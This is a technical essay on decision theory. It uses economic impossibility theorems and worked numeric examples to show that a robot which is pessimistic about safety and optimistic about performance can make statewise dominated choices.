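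Whether the agent combines its objectives before or after evaluating uncertainty makes no difference if it takes ordinary expectations under one prior and adds them with fixed weights, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Tu and colleagues give a less obvious case. The order also makes no difference if the agent judges an outcome by its weakest objective and uncertainty by the worst state, because the smallest number in a table is the same whether one searches by rows or by columns. But if the agent adds its objectives and still judges uncertainty by the worst state, the order can change the result.

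Tu and colleagues recommend robustifying first when the agent will repeat an act many times and cares about the accumulated result, and scalarising first when each run has to go well. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example of why this matters. One policy has 1.5 times the expected return of another on both objectives, but its combined return is zero in every episode. It is the better policy if returns accumulate across episodes and the worse one otherwise.

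However, g still does worse than f over repeated deliveries. If the robot makes a thousand deliveries and the floor is dry on a fraction q of them, its average total value per delivery is 5 + 10q with f and 4 + 10q with g, so f is better by 1 per delivery for any q.

Evaluating first is easier to justify in questions of fairness. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, imagine a policy that gives an income of 1 to one of two people, chosen with equal probability, and nothing to the other. A policymaker who dislikes inequality and looks at each possible result will find inequality in both. If the policymaker first computes each person's expected income, both have 1/2, so there is no inequality. Either procedure is defensible, because people may care about having an equal chance as well as about ending up equal.

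A similar argument might work for safety if people have a claim not to be exposed to a poorly understood danger, even when nothing happens to them. But then the exposure is itself a harm, and the designer can subtract it from the safety value of every outcome in which it occurs. An act that exposes people to such a danger would then have a lower total in every state, so an agent that adds first would take the exposure into account.

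*The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2026) gives a general reason to add the values within each state first. The floor can't be both wet and dry, so what happens in one state can't physically affect what happens in the other. But safety and performance occur together, and one can make up for the other. Other things being equal, it is therefore more plausible to evaluate each state separately than to evaluate each value separately.

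Adding first, though, can make preferences about one value depend on the level of the other. Li and colleagues describe a manager who wants to give extra weight to bad states and still judge each time period separately, but whose preferences about one period depend on what happens in the other. The uniformly pessimistic robot has the same problem with safety. If performance is 0 in both states, it prefers a sure 5 units of safety to 10 in A and 0 in B, by 5 to 2. If performance is 0 in A and 10 in B, it prefers the uncertain safety, by 10 to 7. A designer therefore cannot build a pessimistic safety module that ranks acts without information about their performance. A general theorem rules out any simple compromise.

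### Narrow bracketing

Economists have studied a closely related mistake in people. A narrow bracketer faces several decisions whose results will be added together, but makes each decision as if it were the only one. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, gave people two decisions on one sheet of paper, adapted from a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman:

| Decision | Safe option | Gamble |
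|---|---|---|
| First | Gain £2.40 | 25% chance of gaining £10, otherwise nothing |
| Second | Lose £7.50 | 75% chance of losing £10, otherwise nothing |

Many people dislike risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, so they take the safe option in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is the same gamble plus 10 pence.

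Of the 53 people who made these decisions for real money, 28% chose the dominated combination. Another 45 people saw the four combinations with the sums already worked out, and none of them chose the dominated one. In a survey of the American public with hypothetical stakes in the hundreds of dollars, 66% chose the dominated combination when they saw the decisions separately and 6% when they saw the combinations. The participants evidently preferred more money to less, and those who chose the dominated combination did so because they hadn't added the amounts from the two decisions.

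The two gambles on the sheet are the same, except that every payoff in the first is £10 higher. Someone who makes the dominated choices pays 10 pence, in expected value, to avoid the gamble when it involves gains, but keeps it when it involves losses, even though avoiding it would then cost nothing on average. Switching both choices would leave them with the same risk and an extra 10 pence. Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that if adding a fixed sum to all of a gamble's payoffs changes how much a narrow bracketer would pay to avoid it, that person will choose a dominated combination in some pair of two-option decisions, even if the gambles are independent.

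The exception is a person with constant absolute risk aversion, who would pay the same amount to avoid a gamble no matter how much guaranteed money comes with it. The results of other, independent decisions don't affect what this person should do, so ignoring them is harmless. If the gambles can be correlated, only risk-neutral people are an exception.

These people bracket decisions, while the split agent brackets values. It finds the sure amount of safety that is as good as an act's uncertain safety, does the same for performance, and adds the two. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) distinguishes this procedure from ignoring correlation, which means treating two risks as independent but still working out their combined results. If the agent had a single prior and total value were a simple sum, ignoring correlation would do no harm, because the expectation of a sum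 does not depend on how its parts are correlated. The split agent goes wrong because it applies a worst case or a best case to each part before adding.

In Ke and Zhang's model of bracketing, a person sorts several sources of income, such as a salary, investments and rent, into brackets. For each bracket, the person finds the sure amount that is as good as the bracket's uncertain income, then adds these amounts. If any correlation between the sources is possible, a person who always prefers a better distribution of total income must behave like an expected utility maximiser who looks only at total income, so bracketing can't affect their choices.

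If the sources are all independent, Ke and Zhang find that bracketing can survive, but only with constant absolute risk aversion and the same attitude in every bracket. The second condition counts against having different attitudes for different values. Their theorems concern known probabilities, however, and the split agent maximises expected total value when it knows the probabilities. The theorems show how bracketing affects attitudes toward risk, but f, g and h are needed to show that the same thing happens with ambiguity.

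Ke and Zhang also prove that preferences respect dominance within a group of income sources exactly when all the sources in the group are in one bracket. The analogous fix for a robot would be to combine collisions, spills and near misses into one safety value before applying any pessimism. This would prevent dominated trades between different kinds of harm, but the robot could still make dominated trades between safety and performance.

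Mixing in some evaluation of the total doesn't help either. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that unless a person's risk aversion is constant, even a very slight tendency to bracket narrowly leads to a dominated choice in some situation. The split agent behaves similarly. Suppose an agent gives weight λ to the lowest expected total value and 1 − λ to the split agent's score. It will give up any amount below 6 × (1 − λ) units in every state to move the swing in f from safety to performance. At λ = 0.9, the limit is still 0.6 units.

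Narrow bracketing is very common. In three kinds of experiment, *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) found that the choices of 40–43% of subjects were consistent with narrow bracketing and those of 0–16% with broad bracketing. But Rabin and Weizsäcker regard choices like those in their own experiment as errors by any standard that researchers have proposed, and the way people switch when they see the sums supports this view.

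### What if safety and performance have no common scale?

The payoffs of two gambles are both in money, so nobody doubts that a person should add them. A defender of the split agent can deny that safety and performance can be added in the same way. On a dry floor, f is safer than g by 5 and less productive by 4. On a wet floor, f is less safe by 5 and more productive by 6. Adding these differences makes f better by 1 on both floors, but the sum is meaningless if injuries and deliveries have no common scale. In that case, neither act has the better outcome on either floor.

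This is the best reply available, and it is partly right. The split agent obeys a weaker form of dominance that needs no common scale. It never prefers an act that is worse for both values in every state, because the argument that the uniformly pessimistic agent avoids dominated choices applies to each value separately.

The reply also means that the split agent can't add its two evaluations. Without a common scale, it has only a pair of numbers for each act. It can still choose g, at (5, 7), over f, at (2, 5), because g is higher on both, but it can't use the pairs alone to choose between h, at (2, 8), and a sure 5 units of safety and 4 of performance, because each is higher on one. As *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out about learning systems with several objectives, a list of values for each policy does not determine a decision until someone supplies a function that combines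 them.

So the first problem is that the robot's preferences are incomplete. Even if rationality does not require completeness, a robot at a junction still has to go one way or the other. Tu and colleagues describe methods that find a range of good compromises and leave the choice among them to a human decision-maker, who then has to make the trade-off that the robot avoided. Giving safety absolute priority would also resolve the choice, but the robot would sacrifice any amount of performance for the slightest gain in worst-case safety.

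The defender can't keep an exchange rate for the two evaluations while denying that there is one for outcomes. When an outcome is certain, its lowest expected safety is just its safety, and its highest expected performance is just its performance. Any rate at which the agent trades one evaluation for the other is therefore also a rate at which it trades sure safety for sure performance. So the agent has a total value for each outcome, and acts as if f and g can be compared by that value.

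The rate does not have to be precise. If one unit of safety is worth r units of performance, f has the better outcome on both floors whenever r is between 0.8 and 1.2, but the split agent picks g at every rate. If g's performance is 4 units lower in both states, at 5 and −5, f has the better outcome on both floors at any rate from 0.7 to 1.9, and the split agent still picks g. Defending that choice requires claiming that safety and performance cannot be compared even to within a factor of about two.

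## Can any other rule combine the two attitudes?

The split agent adds its two evaluations. A different rule, such as multiplying them or taking the lower one, might keep both attitudes and still avoid dominated choices. Several theorems in economics bear on this, but they are about whether a society can respect its members' preferences and also have coherent preferences of its own.

We can apply these results here by treating each value as a member of a group. One member ranks acts by their lowest expected safety, the other ranks them by their highest expected performance, and the whole agent takes the place of society. Most of the economists cited below did not have this interpretation in mind. The proofs still apply to values because they use only the rankings, but a premise that is reasonable for people may be less reasonable for values.

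### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the original result in 1955, for lotteries with known probabilities. Suppose that society and each of its members maximise expected utility, and that society obeys the Pareto principle: it is indifferent between two options if everyone is, and it prefers one option if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with positive weights that the theorem doesn't determine. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, review the theorem and the difficulties of extending it to unknown probabilities.

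When probabilities are known, the safety ranking follows expected safety and the performance ranking follows expected performance. So if an agent respects both rankings and maximises expected utility whenever it knows the probabilities, it must value outcomes by a weighted sum of safety and performance, such as total value.

This is enough to rule out every way of combining the split agent's two attitudes. In the earlier example, act g has higher worst-case safety than act f (5 versus 2) and higher best-case performance (7 versus 5). Any rule that respects both rankings must choose g, even though f has the higher total value on either floor. Changing the weights doesn't avoid this conflict, because multiplying the performance figures by a suitable constant recreates it.

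But the example depends on the two attitudes being opposite. A designer might try a milder combination, such as pessimism about safety and ordinary expected value for performance.

### Why an ambiguity-averse member cannot share power

*Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) shows that the milder combination also fails. Its theorem concerns two-part acts, which give one thing if some event E happens and another if it doesn't. The theorem assumes that all the rankings, including society's, are complete, transitive and continuous, and it has four further premises.

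**Regular acts.** Each member, and society, has a set of regular acts from which two-part acts are built. Any mixture of regular acts is regular. Mixing each of a pair of two-part acts with the same regular act never changes the preference between them, so regular acts are no use as hedges. For a maxmin agent, the constant acts are regular, so this premise resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence.

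**The weak sure-thing principle.** Suppose an agent will get z if E doesn't happen, and prefers getting x to y if E does. Replacing z with another regular act must not make the agent prefer y to x. The usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem don't violate this principle, and it follows from monotonicity when the regular acts are constant. Gajdos and colleagues include it among the conditions for regular acts, but it is important enough to state separately.

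**Independent prospects.** For each member, there are two acts, regular for everyone, between which that member has a strict preference and all the others are indifferent. The robot meets this premise because two sure outcomes can differ only in safety or only in performance.

**Pareto.** If every member strictly prefers one act to another, so does society.

Under these premises, society's score for a two-part act must be a weighted sum of the members' scores. If two or more members have positive weight, each of them must be neutral toward ambiguity about E. An ambiguity-averse member therefore has either all the weight or none. This holds whether the other members are neutral, ambiguity-loving or also averse, even if all the members have the same set of priors.

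The proof uses a number that measures an agent's attitude to ambiguity. In the example of the floor that is dry with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, one bet pays 1 unit if the floor is dry and another pays 1 unit if it is wet. Exactly one of them will pay, so an agent that is neutral toward ambiguity gives them values that add up to 1.

| How the agent evaluates bets | Bet on dry | Bet on wet | Sum of the two, minus 1 |
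|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected value | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Expected value with one prior q | q | 1 − q | 0 |
| Highest expected value | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.6 |

The premises imply that each agent has one such number for E, which applies to all bets between regular acts in proportion to the difference between the prizes. If only safety varies in a bet, its outcomes are equally good for performance, so the whole agent's number must equal its number for safety. Bets in which only performance varies likewise require it to equal the number for performance. The split agent would therefore need a number equal to both −0.6 and +0.6. An agent that is pessimistic about safety and neutral about performance would need one equal to both −0.6 and 0. This milder agent also makes the split agent's mistake on acts f and g. If it gives a dry floor a probability of 50% when it evaluates performance, it scores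 f at 7 and g at 9.

Making the numbers equal is not enough either. Suppose the agent is pessimistic about both values and faces a small version of act h, a bet that gives 1 unit of safety if the floor is dry and 1 unit of performance if it is wet. The two prizes are equally good, so this bet and its reverse should each be worth 1. But the agent scores each bet at 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so together they fall short by 1.2, which is twice the common number, 0.6. The shortfall disappears only if the common number is zero, and then both rankings are neutral.

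Gajdos and colleagues give a starker example of this failure, with two states and two members who treat every probability as plausible. Outcome x is worth 0 to the first member and 1 to the second, and outcome y is worth 1 to the first and 0 to the second. Society gives the first member weight λ and the second 1 − λ, so for society x is worth 1 − λ and y is worth λ. An act that gives x in one state and y in the other is worth 0 to both members, since each assumes the worst, so it must be worth 0 to society. But a society that uses the maxmin rule values the act at least as highly as the worse of its two outcomes, so either λ or 1 − λ must be 0, which makes one member a dictator.

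The smooth model has the same problem. Suppose two priors are equally likely to be right, one making E certain and the other making it impossible, and the two members have equal weights. Society is then indifferent among the sure outcomes (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), where each pair lists the two members' utilities. An act that gives (2, 0) if E happens and (0, 2) if it doesn't has the same utility for society either way, so society is also indifferent between this act and (1, 1), whatever the shape of φ. But each member gets 2 under one prior and 0 under the other. With a square-root φ, the act is worth (½ × √2)² = 0.5 to each of them, while (1, 1) is worth 1. Both strictly prefer (1, 1), so society's indifference violates Pareto. The same happens with any strictly concave φ, and Gajdos and colleagues construct similar outcomes for unequal weights.

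### Wider theorems

Gajdos and colleagues only conjectured that a general result holds for models like the smooth one. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves an impossibility for a much larger class of preferences that includes both the maxmin and the smooth models. These preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, obey the independence axiom for lotteries with known probabilities, and satisfy a strict form of monotonicity, so that improving an act in any one state always makes it better. If all the members of society and society itself have preferences in this class, the independent prospects condition holds, and society obeys the full Pareto principle, then they must all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities.

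The robot's two rankings meet these conditions. Every prior in its set gives each floor a probability of at least 0.2, so an improvement on either floor raises both the lowest and the highest expectation. Zuber's theorem needs slightly stronger forms of Pareto and monotonicity than the one by Gajdos and colleagues, but it makes far fewer assumptions about how the agent responds to ambiguity.

Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, reach the same conclusion without assuming expected utility even for lotteries. They arrange an act as a grid:

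| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10 | 0 |
| Performance | 5 | 5 |

Pareto implies that the agent can judge a change in one row without looking at the other. Statewise dominance implies the same for columns. The safety row and the dry column overlap in one cell, and a theorem about overlapping groups shows that the agent can then judge any group of cells separately from the rest. The agent's score is therefore a sum with one term per cell.

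So far each cell can have its own utility function. If the agent's ranking of outcomes is also the same in every state, the functions for the two columns can differ only by a weight. These weights are the probabilities, and each applies to its whole column, so safety and performance must share them. The agent, which started with only dominance and Pareto, therefore maximises expected utility.

For instance, this rules out multiplying the two evaluations. Suppose an act gives safety 10 and performance 1 on a dry floor, and safety 1 and performance 10 on a wet one. Its lowest expected safety is 2.8 and its highest expected performance is 8.2, so it scores about 23. A guaranteed 4 units of each scores 16. The agent therefore prefers the act, even though the product of its safety and performance is only 10 on either floor.

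Mongin and Pivato point out that someone who finds the premises of such a result compelling has a new argument for adding up expected utilities, while someone who finds the conclusion too restrictive has a reason to reject a premise.

### Which premise could the agent give up?

The split agent gives up dominance. Gajdos and colleagues prove that if society needn't obey the weak sure-thing principle, a weighted sum of the members' scores satisfies all their other premises. But society then has no well-defined preferences about what should happen in a particular event. Suppose the robot can choose between two options. On a dry floor, the safer one gives 6 units of safety and 5 of performance, and the more productive one gives 5 of safety and 6 of performance. If both would give nothing on a wet floor, the split agent scores the safer option at 5.2 and the more productive one at 5.8. If both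 would give 10 units of each value on a wet floor, the scores are 15.8 and 15.2. So which outcome the agent prefers on a dry floor depends on what it would have got on a wet one. Gajdos and colleagues conclude that dropping the principle holds society to a lower standard of rationality than its members.

Letting the value of an outcome vary from state to state (giving up state independence) doesn't help. This change allows a society to combine expected utility maximisers who have different probabilities, but the impossibility theorem of Gajdos and colleagues already allows for such variation.

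Another possibility is to drop independent prospects by giving all the members the same preferences over sure outcomes and lotteries, while letting their attitudes to ambiguity differ. For example, averaging the scores of a pessimist and an optimist who both care about total value gives the α-maxmin rule. Zuber thinks it restrictive to assume that people have identical preferences over lotteries. For the robot, the assumption defeats the purpose, because a ranking by safety and a ranking by performance would not agree about every sure outcome.

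Taking the lower of the two scores looks more promising. Gajdos and colleagues say that this rule respects Pareto but that it is unclear which other axioms it obeys. The theorems don't cover the rule because raising the higher of the two values doesn't change the score.

Scoring an act by the lower of its two values still violates dominance. Suppose act h gives 10 units of safety and 0 of performance on a dry floor, and the reverse on a wet one. It scores the lower of 2 and 8, which is 2. A sure 1 unit of each scores 1, so the agent prefers h. But on either floor the lower of h's two values is 0, which the agent ranks below 1 unit of each. If h seems the better choice because its total value is 10 on either floor, that is a good reason not to rank outcomes by their lower value.

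The robot's designer can't use the earlier point about equal chances to defend this choice, because nobody is treated unfairly when an outcome contains safety and no performance. The point might justify the choice if the two values were people, and the economist Peter Diamond used a similar argument against Harsanyi's theorem in 1967.

The remaining option is to weaken Pareto. Zuber notes that if society only has to follow strict preferences that everyone shares, it can let one member decide everything. For the robot, this would mean ranking acts by worst-case safety alone. Another proposal is to apply Pareto only where people have the same beliefs, but the robot's two rankings already share a set of priors, so this changes nothing.

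Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) propose a more useful restriction in *Robust Social Decisions*. Society has to follow a preference its members share only when each member's preference holds under every prior that member considers plausible. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its priors must be ones that all members with positive weight consider plausible. For example, if France puts the probability of severe warming between 10% and 50% and Britain puts it between 40% and 60%, a European policymaker should use probabilities between 40% and 50%.

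A single agent meets this requirement because it has one set of priors. If an act has higher expected safety and higher expected performance under every prior, it also has higher expected total value under every prior. The requirement doesn't apply to acts f and g, because f has higher expected safety under some priors and g does under others. The agent can then be pessimistic, optimistic or anything in between, but only about total value.

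Danan and colleagues also propose a weaker principle for groups whose members share no prior. It applies only to acts whose possible outcomes all members value in the same way, and it too does not constrain society's attitude to ambiguity. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) extends this approach to a planner who worries that its probability models may be misspecified. In both versions, the designer can give the agent any attitude to ambiguity, but the agent no longer has a separate attitude for each value.

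### Should an agent respect agreement between its values?

The case for Pareto is weakest when people agree for incompatible reasons, which the economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. Mongin and Pivato's review gives an example with two states. Person A thinks the first state has a probability of 60%, and person B thinks it has a probability of 40%. A policy gives A 20 in the first state and −10 in the second, and gives B −10 in the first and 20 in the second. Each expects to gain 8, so both support it over a policy that gives them nothing. But each supports it because they think the state in which they gain is more likely, and at least one of them is wrong. They agree only because they disagree about both the facts and what they want.

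This can happen even when people have the same beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both put the probability of the first state between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, and would give Bob the reverse. If both were optimists, each would use the prior most favourable to them, expect to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, and support the reform, even though together they would lose 40 in either state.

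Kurata and Nakamura study people who withhold judgement when their priors disagree. Neither politician is willing to say that keeping the status quo is at least as good as the reform, so under one plausible principle, society should not say so either. They prove that if society follows this principle, a member with more than one prior can influence society's goals only by dictating them, even if everyone has the same priors. They attribute the result to spurious unanimity and avoid it by applying the principle only where people want the same things.

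The split agent's preference for g over f has the same structure. Worst-case safety favours g because the floor may well be wet, while best-case performance favours it because the floor may well be dry. Both evaluations favour g only because they use different probabilities, and no single prior supports both.

There is at least a case for deferring to people's unanimous choices even when their reasoning is doubtful, because people may have a right to make their own mistakes and may know things that the policymaker doesn't. Neither reason applies to safety and performance, because they are not people and one agent evaluates both with the same information. If separate teams with separate data did the two evaluations, their agreement might be evidence that an act was good. But the teams would then have different beliefs, and the designer should pool their data before evaluating anything.

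Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse to judging policies by their final outcomes. A more detailed description treats each outcome as another uncertain prospect, so a society that keeps refining its description may keep reversing its preference. For example, "safety 10 on a dry floor" could conceal uncertainty about who is in the corridor. This makes it hard to decide what counts as a state, but it isn't a reason to choose g, because once the designer has settled on a description, f is better in every state the agent can distinguish.

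So Pareto seems to be the right premise to reject for values inside one agent. Rejecting it allows an agent with a single attitude toward total value to choose f even though g is better on both separate evaluations. But it doesn't justify value-specific attitudes, because the reason for having them was to respect those evaluations.

Some impossibility results for groups matter less for a single agent. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) studies people who may consider some probability distributions more plausible than others and whose preferences may be incomplete. A planner who obeys Pareto must ignore somebody unless there is a distribution that everyone considers most plausible. People whose views differ even slightly can fail this condition, but an agent that uses the same beliefs for all its values automatically meets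 it. The agent would still need a way to choose when its preferences were incomplete.

### Values with different time preferences

Treating an agent's goals as members of a group has a precedent in AI research. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies Harsanyi's theorem to the objectives of a single AI agent. These objectives differ in how quickly they discount future rewards but share the same probabilities.

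Pitis's example is an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing earns a reward of 0.5, and each step of delay halves its value. Working earns 0.3, and each step of delay reduces its value by only 10%. The agent adds the two objectives together:

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

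The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and puts off work for another step. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the agent's ranking and each objective's ranking follow expected utility and never require abandoning an earlier plan, and the agent is indifferent between options that every objective ranks equally. Then the agent must have the same discount rate as every objective that influences its ranking, so objectives with different rates can't be combined. This is because the agent has to use an objective's discount rate when choosing between options that differ only on that objective, much as it had to adopt the safety ranking's attitude to ambiguity in bets where only safety varied.

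The agent can avoid this problem by keeping a record of the past. If the reward for playing depends on how much the agent has already played, it can play once and then work. Pitis shows that this takes only one extra parameter per objective. A record of the past doesn't help the split agent with f and g, because that agent makes its mistake in a single choice, before there is any past to record.

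## Does it help if each value depends on its own source of uncertainty?

In every dominated choice the split agent has made so far, safety and performance both depended on the same unknown fact, the state of the floor. If performance depended on a different unknown fact, the agent could be pessimistic about the floor and optimistic about that other fact without contradicting itself.

### Attitudes that depend on the source

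A source of uncertainty is a group of events that depend on the same unknown process, such as one urn or one market. Ellsberg's other example has two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people are indifferent between betting on red and black in either urn, but would rather bet on the first urn than on the second. They seem to consider the two colours equally likely in both urns but have a different attitude to each urn. People sometimes prefer the more ambiguous source, as in a 1995 study by Tversky and Fox in which basketball fans preferred ambiguous bets on basketball to bets with known odds.

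Ergin and Gul (2009), in *A theory of subjective compound lotteries*, call this issue preference. An agent with issue preference may distinguish between two gambles that give the same chances of the same prizes, if the gambles depend on different issues. Their model treats an act as a lottery in two stages, with one issue, y, resolving before the other, x. In its expected utility version, the score is:

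score of f = the sum, over all y, of P(y) × φ(the sum, over all x, of P(x) × utility of f's outcome in state (x, y))

This is the smooth ambiguity model with y in place of the priors. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes uncertainty about y more than uncertainty about x. Suppose x and y are the colours drawn from the two urns, each equally likely to be red or black, and φ is the square root. The agent then values a bet on x the same as a known 50% chance of winning, and a bet on y the same as a known 25% chance.

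In this model, each outcome has a single utility and can depend on both issues at once. If f is better than g in every state, the inner sum is higher for every y, so f gets the higher score. An agent can therefore have a different attitude to each source and still satisfy statewise dominance.

Cappelli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2019), in *Sources of Uncertainty and Subjective Prices*, evaluate the sources separately and combine them afterwards. An act in their model is a list of prospects, one for each source. The agent replaces each prospect fᵢ with cᵢ(fᵢ), the sure amount that is equally good, and converts this amount into a common unit with an exchange rate δᵢ. A function W then combines the results:

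score of f = W(δ₁(c₁(f₁)), …, δₙ(cₙ(fₙ)))

The exchange rates represent how much the agent cares about a sure outcome from each source. For example, a policymaker might regard 100 deaths from a terrorist attack as equivalent to 1,000 deaths from seasonal flu. The functions cᵢ represent attitudes to uncertainty and can differ between sources. In one version, each source has its own set of priors and cᵢ uses the worst of them. In the version Cappelli and colleagues apply to investment, the agent applies a function v to each sure amount, adds the results with fixed weights, and applies the inverse of v to the sum.

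The split agent fits this framework if safety depends on one source and performance on another. The framework gives the split agent's formula when c₁ is the lowest expected safety, c₂ is the highest expected performance, the exchange rate is one for one, and W is addition.

But this doesn't yet show that the split agent avoids dominated choices. Cappelli and colleagues require an agent to prefer f to g when f is at least as good as g on every source taken separately. That condition doesn't apply to a choice between a safer act and a more productive one, which is the kind of choice the split agent got wrong.

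### A proof that separate sources are enough

Suppose safety depends only on x, performance depends only on y, and every pair (x, y) is possible. Let f be at least as good as g in total value in every state. Then, for every x and every y:

(f's safety at x) − (g's safety at x) ≥ (g's performance at y) − (f's performance at y)

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y. Since any x can occur with any y, the smallest value of the left side, c, is at least the largest value of the right side. Then f's safety is at least g's safety plus c for every x, and f's performance is at least g's performance minus c for every y. If c is negative, f is less safe than g for some x, but its performance is higher by at least as much for every y.

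Adding c to an act's safety in every state raises its lowest expected safety by c, and subtracting c from its performance in every state lowers its highest expected performance by c. So f's lowest expected safety is at least g's plus c, and f's highest expected performance is at least g's minus c. When the agent adds the two, the constants cancel, so f scores at least as high as g.

The split agent therefore satisfies statewise dominance for these acts, however different its two attitudes are. The earlier impossibility theorems don't apply because they assume that the set of acts includes some in which both values depend on the same event. Here, no available act makes performance depend on the floor.

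The proof relies on how the scores respond when a constant is added in every state. Suppose an agent instead uses expected utility for safety, with a square-root utility function, and adds the equivalent sure amount of safety to performance. Act f gives 10 or 0 units of safety, each with a known probability of 50%, and 11 units of performance. Act g gives 5 more units of safety than f in each state, so 15 or 5, but only 5 units of performance. The total value is 21 or 11 for f and 20 or 10 for g, so g is worse in both states. The agent still picks g, because f's safety is equivalent to a sure 2.5 units and g's to about 9.3, which gives f a score of 13.5 and g a score of 14.3. Adding 5 units of safety in each state raised the safety score by almost 7, which is more than the 6 units of performance lost.

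Ke and Zhang's exception for independent income sources requires constant absolute risk aversion because it depends on the same response to constants. It also requires the same attitude in every bracket, because their version of dominance compares probability distributions of total income. Moving a gamble from one income source to another leaves that distribution unchanged, so the agent has to be indifferent to the move. Statewise dominance is less demanding because it doesn't rank a bet on the floor against a similar bet on something else, since the two bets pay in different states.

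For example, suppose the probability that the floor is dry and the probability that a lift is working both lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The split agent assigns a value of 0.2 to getting 1 unit of safety if the floor is dry, and a value of 0.8 to getting 1 unit of performance if the lift is working. Someone who thinks that only the probabilities and the total value should matter will object to this difference, but someone who accepts issue preference has no reason to object.

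### How the separation fails

The delivery robot might seem to meet the conditions of the proof. Suppose its safety depends on its speed and the floor, and its performance on its speed and whether the lift is working:

| Speed | Safety, dry floor | Safety, wet floor | Performance, lift working | Performance, lift out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 6 | 5 | −12 |
| Medium | 5 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Fast | 0 | −4 | 12 | 5 |

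The probabilities of a dry floor and of a working lift again lie between 0.2 and 0.8, in any combination. If the robot has to choose one speed in advance, the three speeds score 8.4, 8.8 and 7.4, so it chooses medium. The proof guarantees that no other fixed speed is better in every state.

Now suppose the robot will find out whether the lift is working before it sets off, and can plan its speed accordingly. One plan is to go slowly if the lift is working and fast if it isn't. This plan has a performance of 5 either way, but its safety now depends on the lift as well as the floor:

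| State | Total value, always medium | Total value, speed depends on the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, lift working | 14 | 15 |
| Wet floor, lift working | 10 | 11 |
| Dry floor, lift out | 4 | 5 |
| Wet floor, lift out | 0 | 1 |

The flexible plan is better by 1 in every state, but the split agent scores it at only 3.8. To find the plan's lowest expected safety, which is −1.2, it assumes a 0.2 probability that the lift is working. When it evaluates the performance of the medium speed, it assumes 0.8. It therefore prefers to go at medium speed whatever it finds out about the lift.

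The robot's physical environment is the same in both cases. The only change is that the robot can take a safety precaution in response to news about performance, as most useful robots can. If an agent slows down when it has time to spare, its safety depends on whatever determines how much time it has.

A common cause can also link the two values. For example, a power cut that darkens the corridor and stops the lift would affect both the robot's safety and its performance. Cappelli and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explicitly cover prospects that depend on several sources, such as European and American assets that are both exposed to a financial crisis in Asia. They suggest including the Asian events in each market's states, so that a European state specifies both what happens in Europe and whether there is a crisis in Asia. The agent can then evaluate each asset, but the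 proof no longer works, because a European state with a crisis can't occur together with an American state without one.

Even if every combination is possible, some may be so unlikely that satisfying statewise dominance means very little. Suppose that the performance of the original act g depends on rain outside instead of on the floor. Act f still gives 5 units of performance, with 10 units of safety on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one. Act g gives 5 units of safety, with 9 units of performance if it doesn't rain and −1 if it does. The floor nearly always gets wet when it rains and stays dry when it doesn't, so every prior assigns a total probability of at most 1% to the other two combinations, rain with a dry floor and no rain with a wet one.

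Act f no longer dominates g, because g is better by 9 in the rare case of a wet floor without rain. But f is better by at least 1 in every other case, so its expected total value is higher by at least 0.9 under every prior. If the probabilities of a dry floor and of no rain each range from 0.2 to 0.8, the split agent still scores f at 7 and g at 12. It satisfies statewise dominance only because of a case it considers almost impossible.

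To rule this out, the set of priors must combine every plausible probability for the floor with every plausible probability for the rain, so that what the robot believes about one doesn't restrict what it can believe about the other. The same proof then works with expected values in place of values. The advantage of f in expected safety depends only on the probabilities for the floor, and its disadvantage in expected performance depends only on those for the rain. So if f has a higher expected total value under every prior, there is again a constant c between the advantage and the disadvantage.

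### Attaching the attitudes to the sources

A designer who likes the split agent's choices among fixed speeds can get them from a different rule, which applies to total value:

score of f = the highest, over plausible probabilities for the lift, of the lowest expected total value over plausible probabilities for the floor

The expected values here treat the floor and the lift as independent. The rule is an example of the dual-self model described earlier, so an agent that follows it satisfies statewise dominance for all acts. Each set in the collection pairs one probability for the lift with all the plausible probabilities for the floor.

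| Plan | Split agent | Pessimistic about the floor, optimistic about the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Medium | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Fast | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Speed depends on the lift | 3.8 | 9.8 |

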